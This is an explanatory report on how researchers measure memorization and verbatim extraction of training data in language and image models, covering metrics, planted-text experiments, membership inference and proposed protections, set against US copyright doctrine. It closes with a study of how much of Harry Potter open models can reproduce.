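# Measuring when AI models reproduce their training material and when they transform it

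## What reproducing and transforming mean, in computing and in copyright law

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or code after training on very large collections of existing works. Most of their output matches no single work in the collection, but sometimes a model produces a page of a novel, a photograph or a song lyric almost exactly as it appeared in the training data. Researchers, publishers and AI companies have tried to measure how often this happens and how close the copies are, and judges increasingly need to know. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the copying of works for training, and a growing number challenge outputs that match or resemble a particular work.

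The measurements need to be read with some care because programmers and lawyers use "copy" and "similar" to mean somewhat different things, and "transform" has two senses within copyright law alone.

### How a model can output a copy without looking up a file

A language model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness among the most likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the task with a line from Dickens. After "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of", many people would guess "foolishness", some because they remember the book and others because they work out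 that the sentence needs an opposite of "wisdom". Nobody can tell from one correct word whether a person or a model remembered the text or worked out the answer.

The probabilities come from training. Developers start with random numbers as the model's parameters, or weights. They run passages through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights to make the actual token slightly more likely. Over a huge collection of text, the weights mostly come to encode general patterns of grammar, fact and style. They can also encode an exact sequence, especially when a passage occurs many times in the data. The Copyright Office describes a test of Meta's Llama 3 by Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues. They used Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which general knowledge of English alone would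 never produce. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a 20% chance, and it gave each later word more than 90%. Multiplied together, those figures mean that software sampling from them would complete the sentence from its first word more than 14% of the time.

Many image generators work by diffusion, which Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann explain for lawyers in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023). In training, developers take captioned images, add noise to each one in steps until it looks like static, and teach a neural network to remove the noise. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. Each pass removes some noise and brings the picture closer to the user's prompt. The result is usually a new picture, but if the network has learned one particular picture for a caption closely enough, it can turn the noise into that picture.

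The advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out to the Copyright Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images took up around 80,000. This difference is a good argument that the model cannot contain all of its training images, but it could still contain some of them.

### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes memorization, regurgitation and extraction, which arguments about copying tend to conflate. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone can, by any means, reconstruct from the model an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is regurgitation that the user deliberately causes.

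Memorization is therefore a property of the weights, settled during training, while regurgitation and extraction are events that happen when someone runs the model. Every regurgitated passage proves memorization. A failed attempt at extraction proves much less, since a better prompt may succeed tomorrow. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare the Google Books database, which holds scans of every page. Google shows searchers snippets of an eighth of a page, and permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one whole page in ten. The withheld pages are in the database all along. (Whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a legal copy of it is a further question, on which a German and an English court have reached opposite results.)

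The definition does not cover every output that resembles training material. Cooper and Grimmelmann show images, made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3, of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognisable, but no Star Wars film contains such a scene, so the images copy no training image and are not evidence of memorization. They may still raise a copyright problem, so a study can report zero memorization for a model whose outputs infringe copyright.

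The copy must also come from the model's weights rather than the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening speech of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and told it to repeat the words, which it did. It repeated a parody they had written just as well, although the parody was almost certainly not in its training data. ChatGPT could repeat both texts because they were in the prompt.

Chatbots that search the web raise the same issue less obviously. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that when Anthropic's Claude is asked which show won the main drama award at the 2024 Emmys, it can write search queries, receive the full text of news articles from the search software, and answer with those articles added to its prompt. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The Office regards the fetching itself as reproduction, and news publishers object to it strongly. But if the answer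 repeats a paragraph from one of the articles, the paragraph came from the fetched page and is not evidence of what the model memorized. Anyone counting copied news in chatbot answers therefore has to know whether the search function was on.

### Ways of scoring a match

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "The old ferry crossed the river twice daily until the bridge opened", and a model outputs it with the seventh of its twelve words changed from "twice" to "once".

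| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Is the whole sentence identical? | 0 |
| Shared five-word sequences | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| Longest unbroken run | 6 of 12 words | 50% |
| Word-by-word agreement | 11 of 12 words | 92% |

A twelve-word sentence contains eight overlapping five-word sequences. Five of them include the seventh word, so replacing that one word changes most of the sequences. None of the four scores is a mistake.

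Large studies often use exact match because it takes little compute and its results are hard to dispute. Researchers typically give the model a prefix, say fifty tokens of a training passage, and check whether the next fifty tokens are identical to the original. Fifty tokens are about 25 words of English, long enough that a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, exact match undercounts copying. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B's output differs slightly from Fitzgerald's text when the model picks the most likely token at every step, so an exact test of that output detects no copying.

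That example comes from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), which allows for small differences by counting edits with two distances. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The two can differ greatly when a word is missing. In its complaint against OpenAI, the *New York Times* showed GPT-4 reproducing an article on the city's taxi industry with "yellow cabs" where the paper had printed "signature yellow cabs". That is one deletion under Levenshtein distance, but comparing the texts position by position, as Hamming distance does, makes almost every later word a mismatch.

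Counting near-verbatim matches raises the totals. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers publish its training data, on passages from Wikipedia. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it. The exact test found 1.42% of passages extractable, and the near-verbatim test found 2.57%. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) treats strict equality as too stringent for outputs running to thousands of tokens. It instead requires a match to be both close and long enough to make memorization by far the most likely explanation.

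N-gram measures count shared sequences of n words, as in the second row of the table. *Memorization* (2025), a study of how well models reproduce whole books, reports one n-gram measure, BLEU, and two related measures, ROUGE-L and Jaccard similarity. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Jaccard similarity ignores order and compares the sets of words in the two texts, so the ferry sentences, which share 9 of 11 distinct words, score 82%.

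None of these scores measures meaning. The altered ferry sentence matches the original at 92% but describes half as much service. *ENGRAM* (2025), a paper on memory for chatbots, criticizes word-overlap scores for the same reason, using the example of two sentences that give the same person's birth month as March and as February.

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) got OLMo 2 13B to produce a maths question nearly identical to one in its training set, except that most of the multiple-choice options had different numbers. The embeddings of the two texts had a similarity score of 0.986. Their edit similarity, defined as 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text, was 0.699, below the 0.9 that some developers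 require before they call a text memorized. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching would have missed at least nine tenths of what they extracted.

I would not carry that estimate over to copyright.

 

Barbero and colleagues wanted to know whether an output would serve as training data as well as the original, and comparing meaning suits that purpose. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) calls embedding similarity the loosest notion of textual overlap, since a free rewording that keeps the gist can still score high, and copyright largely leaves that gist free for anyone to use. The cut-off is also a choice, and Barbero and colleagues set theirs at 0.95 by hand after looking at samples.

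The remaining option is to ask a judge, human or machine. One test in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to decide whether one text is a reformulation or summary of another. A judge can catch a paraphrase that shares no phrase with its source, but nobody can recompute the verdict by hand.

### What copyright protects, and when copying is lawful

Copyright covers expression but not ideas or facts. The legal scholar Hickey (2016) writes in *Reframing Similarity Analysis in Copyright* that in nonfiction, the choice of words tends to count as expression, while anyone may restate the thesis in a new way. An owner who sues must show that the defendant copied original elements of the work. Because inexact copies can infringe, US courts ask whether the two works are "substantially similar", and they have at least half a dozen tests for this. Some tests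 depend on whether an ordinary observer would find the same aesthetic appeal in both works. In the federal courts of the western states, the judge first analyzes the works element by element, and the jury then compares them as a whole. Hickey doubts that the choice of test decides many cases and thinks the framing of the comparison matters more.

One of his framing problems bears directly on measurement. Whether copying is substantial can depend on whether it is measured against the original work or the work that copies it. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court described the copied words as an insubstantial part of the original book and also as 13% of the infringing article. There is also no safe number of words to copy. In two rulings that Cooper and Grimmelmann compare, one court held that "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the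 film, and another held that the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant" had no copyright protection.

Even substantial copying may be lawful as fair use, a defence that the defendant must prove. Congress listed four factors for courts to weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the original work
- the amount and importance of the portion taken
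- the effect on the original's market or value

Copyright law uses "transform" in two senses. The Copyright Act gives owners control over derivative works, which include translations, abridgments and any other form in which the original is "recast, transformed, or adapted". In this sense, transforming means changing the content, and doing it without permission is a reason for liability. Under the first fair use factor, a "transformative" use has a further purpose or a different character, which counts in the defendant's favour. Andy Warhol altered Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince to make a screenprint, which his foundation licensed to a magazine. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that this use had substantially the same purpose as the photograph, and the first factor went against the foundation.

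A verbatim copy can be lawful, as a federal appeals court held in 2015 when it ruled that Google's scanning of whole books to make them searchable was fair use. It can also be lawful simply because the work is in the public domain, like Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, which Cooper and Grimmelmann mention. Infringement does not require verbatim copying. An unlicensed translation of a novel still in copyright would score close to zero on every word-matching measure, but it would infringe unless a defence applied. In 2015 a jury found that Robin Thicke's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up", though the song was not a verbatim copy.

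Judges have started to apply these ideas to AI. In 2025, as Lemley and Cooper recount, two California judges held that copying books to train language models was fair use, and one stressed that the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of market harm. A Delaware court rejected the fair use defence for Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters's case summaries to compete with it. In 2024, a court rejected the theory that everything a model produces is a derivative work of its training data, but claims that particular outputs are substantially similar to particular works have survived motions to dismiss. Plaintiffs with such claims have to compare texts, so they need measurements.

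### Four questions to ask of any number

Much of the disagreement over published figures arises because researchers leave out what they counted, the total they counted from, the baseline they compared it with, or how they prompted the model.

Measures of reproduction can count identical strings, near-identical strings or looser matches. The Copyright Office observes that memorization may appear more common if the term includes recognisable material, such as a cartoon character's visual traits independent of any particular drawing.

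Meta told the Copyright Office that one study had found a memorization rate of about 1%. One percent of a novel would be a few pages, but the study's training set had more than 200 million documents, and the Office replied that even 1% may not be trivial at that scale.

A baseline is the amount of matching to expect without any copying. When Milad Nasr and colleagues searched ChatGPT's output for training text, they found the ten-token phrase "I mean, it was dark, but" in their reference collection. They discounted it because people often write such phrases independently. They treated longer matches, such as part of an author's biography, as stronger evidence of copying.

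What we can conclude from a copied output depends on the prompt. The *Times* obtained its articles from GPT-4 with prompts that ranged from one sentence to several paragraphs of the original. OpenAI answered that this was "not typical or allowed user activity", which can be true even though the outputs show that the model had memorized the articles. Because the *Times* chose its prompts to elicit copies, its results don't estimate how often an ordinary user would receive one.

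## Planted texts: comparing models trained with and without a passage

A language model can complete a passage from a document correctly without having memorized the document. The passage may be predictable, like the line from Dickens, or the model may have learned it from a website that quotes the document.

Researchers can train one model on data that includes the text and a control model on the same data without it, then compare how well each reproduces the text. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a commercial chatbot, but some researchers who train their own models have planted texts in the training data for this purpose.

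### Leaving one document out

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the comparison into a score. For a document x:

*counterfactual memorization of x = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x*

The "score on x" is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the true text before each one.

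Training involves chance, and the random variation in a single run can be larger than the effect of one document, so comparing a single pair of models is not enough. Training new models for every document would take far too much computing. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 of the 400 models, and the same models could be used to measure the effect of every document.

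A news report about a Texas student whose school withdrew his suspension scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on the report predicted its tokens correctly 28 percentage points more often than models trained without it. An automated notice about new stock options scored 0.04. The collection held many such notices with the company names and prices changed, so models not trained on this one could still predict most of it.

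More generally, among documents with near-duplicates in the collection, the score tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose. That suits a privacy researcher looking for rare details, but it could mislead a copyright owner. If a thousand websites quote a poem, removing one of those pages from the training data barely changes the model, so the page scores close to zero even if the model can recite the whole poem. Someone who wants to know whether the model memorized the poem has to leave out every copy.

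A high score doesn't prove that a model can reproduce the document either. Zhang and colleagues supplied the correct preceding text at each step. A model that predicts many more tokens correctly with this help may still depart from the document within a sentence when it continues from its own output.

### Canaries and exposure

Researchers can also plant a text that nobody could predict. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. When they typed the sentence up to "078-", the model supplied the remaining digits. The model was much smaller than its training data, so it couldn't have stored all of it, and they had stopped training before it started to do worse on new text.

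They call such a planted secret a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. To measure how well a model has memorized one, they list every secret that could have filled the same slot, rank them by the probability the model gives each, and calculate the canary's exposure:

*exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)*

A six-digit code, for example, has a million possible values, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9. If the model ranks the true code first, the second term is zero and the exposure is 19.9 bits, the maximum. A rank of 1,000 gives about 10 bits. A code that wasn't in the training data gets a random rank, on average near the middle of the list, where the exposure is 1 bit.

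The control group here is the set of codes that the researchers could have planted but didn't, so a single model is enough. The maximum score depends on the number of possible codes, so a four-digit code can't score above 13.3 bits even if the model has memorized it perfectly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses exposure to test models after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), also warns that values depend on the candidate set.

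Exposure can also be high when the model would never output the secret unprompted. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017", and the model ranked that number first out of a billion. But it gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so choosing the most probable digit at each step would have produced a different number. In a test of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about a thousand times more likely than a random alternative but still an improbable output.

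### Hubble: planting books, biographies and test questions

Random digits are not the kind of text that leads to lawsuits, and results for codes may not carry over to prose. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) planted ordinary writing in the training data of much larger models. Its main experiment has eight models, four trained on web text alone and four on the same web text with planted material added. Within each group, the models have either 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens.

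The planted material included:

- passages of 1,000 characters from popular and obscure books on Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain works, and from Wikipedia articles on recent events
- one sentence from each of many pairs with the same meaning and different wording
- biographies of invented people, giving details such as birthplace, university, email address and an ID number, along with real court records and chat logs
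- questions and answers from standard tests of AI models

Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted texts, to keep the counts accurate. The planted texts, including repeats, amounted to 0.08% of the smaller training set. Because the assignment was random, passages with zero copies are a fair control for those with 16, and both can be tested in the same model.

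Repetition had a large effect, and bigger models needed fewer copies to show it. The number of copies needed also depended on the measure. With four copies of each Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned higher probability to the planted passages than to the unplanted ones. But when Wei and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and asked for the next 100, it was no better at reproducing planted passages word for word than unplanted ones until there were 16 copies. They conclude that numerical measures are unlikely to settle copyright debates on their own.

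The paired sentences come closest to what copyright protects, since they state the same fact and differ only in expression. With as few as four copies, the models began to favour the wording they had trained on. A slight preference for one wording is far from reproducing it, but it does distinguish memory of the words from knowledge of the fact.

Wei and colleagues had expected the models to memorize popular books better than obscure ones, because people discuss popular books more online. The smaller models showed no difference and the larger ones only a slight one. This gives the owners of famous books little reassurance, because the researchers had removed web pages that shared long stretches of text with the planted passages, and such extra copies are probably a big part of what puts a famous book at risk.

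#### Dilution and forgetting

The training data for the 500-billion-token models contained the same planted copies as the data for the 100-billion-token models, spread among five times as much other text. On nearly all the tests, the models trained on more data memorized less at a given number of copies. Wei and colleagues recommend this dilution as a way for developers to reduce the risk. It works in Hubble because the number of copies stays fixed. A developer who collects five times as much of the web may also collect five times as many copies of a popular passage, and then the passage's share of the data doesn't fall.

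Memorization also depended on when the planted texts appeared in training. In six further models with 1 billion parameters, the texts appeared during only part of the training. A model that saw them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. Versions saved during training show that memorization rises while the copies keep appearing and fades once they stop. So a court could not work out what a finished model had memorized even from a complete list of its training data, with the number of copies of each work.

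#### The invented biographies

How well a model recalls a planted biography depends on how much of it the questioner already knows. Given everything in a biography except one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply the detail almost every time, even with only 16 copies of the biography in its training data. Given just the person's name, it did much worse. None of the models could produce a person's ID number from the name alone, though they could pick it out of a list or write it when given the rest of the biography.

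The control models weren't trained on any text about these fictional people, but they could often guess a nationality from a name. Without the controls, a researcher might have counted the same guesses from the other models as leaks.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at choosing the right detail from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies. It had learned the facts without one fixed wording, and a search for matching strings would miss that kind of memory. (Leaks of real people's data raise further problems, which have a section of their own.)

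Wei and colleagues decided they could not use one of the planted tests, ELLie, to study dilution. ELLie is a set of questions about sentences with words left out. The control models scored close to zero on it, while the models trained with planted material got more than half right, including on questions with zero copies in the training data. Many ELLie questions share the same first sentence, and questions very similar to the "unseen" ones had ended up in the training data by chance.

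### Completing text after its removal

The ELLie problem is a small example of a general difficulty in being sure that a text is absent from a training set. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by removing text instead of planting it. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Then they gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. This gave them 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens. They deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

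The new model still completed about 40% of them.

Liu and colleagues then searched the original data for passages similar to a random selection of the survivors, and found near-duplicates for every one. The filter had left these in because a copy with a different comma or one changed word isn't an exact match. They also tried harsher filters. The strictest deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, and about 1% of the sequences still survived. Most of those were patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had independently composed a distinctive passage.

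For a copyright owner, the 40% is mostly evidence about filters, because the models had learned the text from copies that the filters missed. But it undermines the usual meaning of "in the training set", which rests on a search for shared sequences of some chosen length. A developer who chooses a length of 50 can truthfully report that an article isn't in the data, even when hundreds of slightly altered copies are. If the length is five, almost any article counts as being in the data because common phrases match.

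A developer could also exploit the definition. Liu and colleagues took texts too recent for existing models to have seen and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens, chosen at random, with random tokens. After a little further training on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. A standard check for overlap between the training data and the original would have found little or nothing.

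The same findings weaken an inference that plaintiffs may want to draw about where a developer got a text. If a chatbot completes a newspaper's article, it very probably trained on the article's words, but those words may have come from a site that had copied the newspaper. This matters a good deal if the newspaper alleges that the developer scraped its website, but much less if it alleges that the model reproduces its writing.

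### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. The simplest method measures the probability the model assigns to the text, which should be higher if the model trained on it. Hubble is a good test of this method because Wei and colleagues know which texts they planted in the training data. The table gives the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen planted text above a randomly chosen unplanted one, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Random guessing would score 0.5.

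| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure books, 1B model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Obscure books, 8B model | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies, 8B model | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a text that appears once, the method is barely better than chance. More elaborate versions do somewhat better when a text appears a moderate number of times, but they too are close to chance for a single copy. Some earlier studies reported better results, but they compared Wikipedia articles from before a model's cut-off date with articles from after it, and a program can often tell those apart by subject matter without using the model.

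Correctly guessing that a text was in the training data doesn't establish that the model memorized it or can reproduce it. The Wikipedia passages with four copies left a statistical trace in a model that couldn't recite them. Conversely, the models that Liu and colleagues retrained could recite sequences that their exact filter had classed as absent from the training data. Membership inference can help show whether a developer used a work, which matters in litigation, but showing that anyone could extract the work from the model requires a separate test.

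### Limiting the difference: near access-freeness

Developers might also be able to prevent copying by comparing two models. Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this in 2023, called near access-freeness. Saha, Huang and colleagues (2026) define it in *The Access–Similarity Lens* before criticizing it. The definition compares the real model with a "safe" model that never had access to the protected work. The real model is near access-free if, for any prompt, it is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to give any particular output. The smaller k is, the closer the two models are.

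If the safe model has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of writing a certain paragraph and k is 10, the real model's chance is at most 1 in 2⁹⁰, which is still negligible. One way to build such a system is to split the training data in two, train a model on each half, and release an output only if neither of these models gives it a much lower probability than the main model does. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half will give a copy of it a very low probability, and the system will withhold the copy. This method fails if both halves contain quotations from the work, because then neither model is safe. Duplicates of this kind also caused problems for Liu and colleagues.

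Aloni Cohen raised a different objection in 2025. The limit applies to each answer separately, but a user can ask as many questions as they like. In the example above, a user could ask for the paragraph one word at a time. A safe model might give the right next word a chance of one in a thousand, and multiplying that by 2¹⁰ allows the real model to produce it almost every time. The user could then get the whole paragraph while each answer stays within the limit. Cohen showed that people can extract training data from models that satisfy the definition, and Saha and colleagues extended the result to particular works. For any fixed k above zero, they construct a model that meets the limit and still lets an attacker recover a chosen work almost every time. These constructed examples prove that the definition alone can't rule out leaks, though not that every near access-free model leaks.

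Cohen's repair is a narrower "blameless" protection that covers only users who are not trying to copy. If such a user would be unlikely to produce a copy in a "clean room", with a model that had no access to the work, they should also be unlikely to produce one with the real model. That seems a fair standard for an ordinary customer who worries about infringing by accident, but it offers little to an author who worries about people seeking a free copy of the book.

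### Access and similarity as two games

Saha and colleagues examine what the model itself contains rather than what it outputs. US copyright plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. The framework turns each requirement into a game between a plaintiff and a developer.

In the access game, the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without the work. Training without it means leaving out everything that shares the work's protected expression, so that copies from other websites don't remain in the data. The plaintiff then examines the model and guesses whether it was trained on the work. An accusation is strong evidence if the plaintiff's method usually flags models that were trained on the work and rarely flags those that weren't. In the similarity game, the plaintiff has partial knowledge of the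 work, such as an image's caption, and tries to reconstruct the work from the model. The plaintiff succeeds if the result is close enough to the original on a chosen measure.

The framework lets a plaintiff check a developer's promises. If a developer claims that no method with a 1% rate of false accusations can be right more than 5% of the time, a plaintiff can refute the claim by finding such a method.

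Saha and colleagues proved that a developer can meet both standards with differential privacy, a way of training that adds noise so that no single item can change the model much. They also fine-tuned a language model and an image generator and tried known attacks on them. Differential privacy made both kinds of attack much less successful but somewhat reduced quality. The output filter based on near access-freeness made little difference, even when they set it to reject most outputs.

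The proof guarantees less protection than the experiment measured. It caps the plaintiff's success rate at roughly the false accusation rate multiplied by e^ε, where a larger ε means weaker privacy. The strictest setting tested was ε = 5, and e⁵ is about 148. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the cap is therefore about 148%, which places no limit on the plaintiff's success. The experiment did find real protection against the attacks tested, but a cleverer attack might do better.

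The similarity game also requires a measure of how alike two works are. Saha and colleagues used standard metrics for shared words, meaning and visual resemblance, and they acknowledge that no single distance can capture protected expression. They leave fair use and market harm out of the framework.

### When retraining is too expensive

Hubble took about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, even though its largest training set is only a thirtieth the size of the one Meta used for Llama 3. Retraining a commercial model for each disputed book would take too much computing to be practical.

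Developers can put many experiments into one training run, as Hubble does and as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) recommends in its title, but they have to plan them before training starts. For a model that already exists, a different model can serve as the control. Liu and colleagues checked their surviving sequences against GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar design trained on other data. If both models complete a sequence, it is probably a predictable pattern. The check can fail when both training sets contain the same text, which is common for famous texts.

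Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, test for memorization without a second model. They compare how likely the model is to produce a passage after its true opening with how likely it is to produce the same passage after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. "United States of America" is fairly likely after many openings, so producing it is not evidence that the model memorized a particular document. A passage that becomes likely only after its own opening probably comes from memory. By this test, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that older methods would have labelled as memorized were merely common.

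The 90% comes from names four tokens long, which copyright rarely protects. The more relevant figure is for 50-token passages from a public extraction contest, each of which occurred only once in the training data. About 40% of the passages that counted as memorized under the older method failed the new test. The new test should also work better than counterfactual memorization for the poem on a thousand websites. The poem's second verse is very unlikely after a random opening, however many copies the model has seen, so the model would still count as having memorized it.

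Tiwari and colleagues compared their score with true counterfactual memorization on only 50 phrases, which required training 50 extra models, and found a correlation of 0.71. That is high enough to rank passages by how likely they are to be memorized, but not to measure precisely how much a model memorized any one of them. The method also requires the model's probabilities and a sample of its training data, and they have tested it only on models that weren't further trained as chatbots.

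## Extracting a whole book: Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone

Researchers who can't retrain a model usually use the exact-match test. They give the model 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50. In the most common version, called discoverable extraction, the model picks the most likely token at each step, so each passage gets a single yes or no. Developers including Google and Meta have published results from this test when releasing models.

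The test grew out of work in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to output pieces of its training text word for word. Over the next two years, other researchers refined the method and applied it to larger models. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. According to *Extracting books from production language models*, their longest verbatim string was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly two pages of a novel.

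A yes-or-no test of a single output can miss text that the model would reproduce on other tries. Llama 1 13B fails such a test on the *Great Gatsby* passage mentioned earlier because its output is slightly wrong. But Cooper and colleagues calculated that with the usual sampling among the likeliest tokens, the model outputs Fitzgerald's exact words 14.3% of the time, almost as often as the slightly wrong version (14.8%).

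### From yes or no to a probability

Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the probability that a model outputs the exact continuation. Nobody has to sample any text to find it. The tester runs the true passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each true token given everything before it, and multiplies:

*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

This product shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. If a model gives each token a 90% chance, which is high for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a 100-token continuation has a probability of about 0.003%. So a probability of even a few percent for 50 exact tokens means the model gave nearly every token a probability close to 100%.

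In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that a model would exactly complete the sentence about "careless people" in *The Great Gatsby*. For Llama 1 30B it is 35.2%, which requires an average probability of nearly 98% per token. The average number of attempts needed is 1 divided by the probability of completing the sentence, so it is about 2.8 for Llama 1 30B and more than 62 for Microsoft's Phi 4.

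The average can mislead someone who wants to be fairly sure of getting a copy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Hayes and colleagues therefore use this formula:

*chance of at least one exact copy in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

When p is 1%, it takes 100 attempts on average to get a copy, but there is still a 37% chance of getting none in the first 100. A 90% chance of getting at least one copy takes about 229 attempts when p is 1%, and six when p is 35.2%. A program can easily make 229 attempts, though hardly anyone would do so by hand.

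### Fifty books and seventeen models

Cooper and colleagues used this measure to find how much of individual books a model had memorized. They tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta has acknowledged using to train the first Llama models.

The researchers didn't know how developers had divided the books for training, so they took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would output the next 50 exactly. They then measured how much of the book was covered by continuations whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

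The table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | p ≥ 75% | p ≥ 50% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 16.75% | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 1.69% | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
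| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.22% | 0.26% | 0.32% | 0.34% |

The 90.89% is the share of the novel's text that falls in 50-token passages Llama 3.1 70B reproduces exactly, at least once in a hundred tries, when prompted with the preceding 50 tokens. It does not mean that the model will output nine tenths of the novel on request. For *Sandman Slim* the share is 0.38%, or about one page in a 300-page book.

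Pythia 12B was trained on both novels but memorized almost nothing of either, so proof that a book was in the training data is weak evidence of how much of it a model can reproduce. Model size matters, but a larger model isn't always more likely to reproduce a given passage. Llama 1 65B is less likely than Llama 1 30B to complete the "careless people" sentence.

An average over a large collection hides these differences, so it is the wrong measure for a claim about one book. If a model had memorized one book out of 200 as thoroughly as Llama 3.1 70B memorized *Harry Potter*, and the other 199 as little as Llama memorized *Sandman Slim*, the average share extracted would be 0.8%. A developer could truthfully call memorization rare on that evidence, while J.K. Rowling could truthfully say that the model had memorized nearly her whole book.

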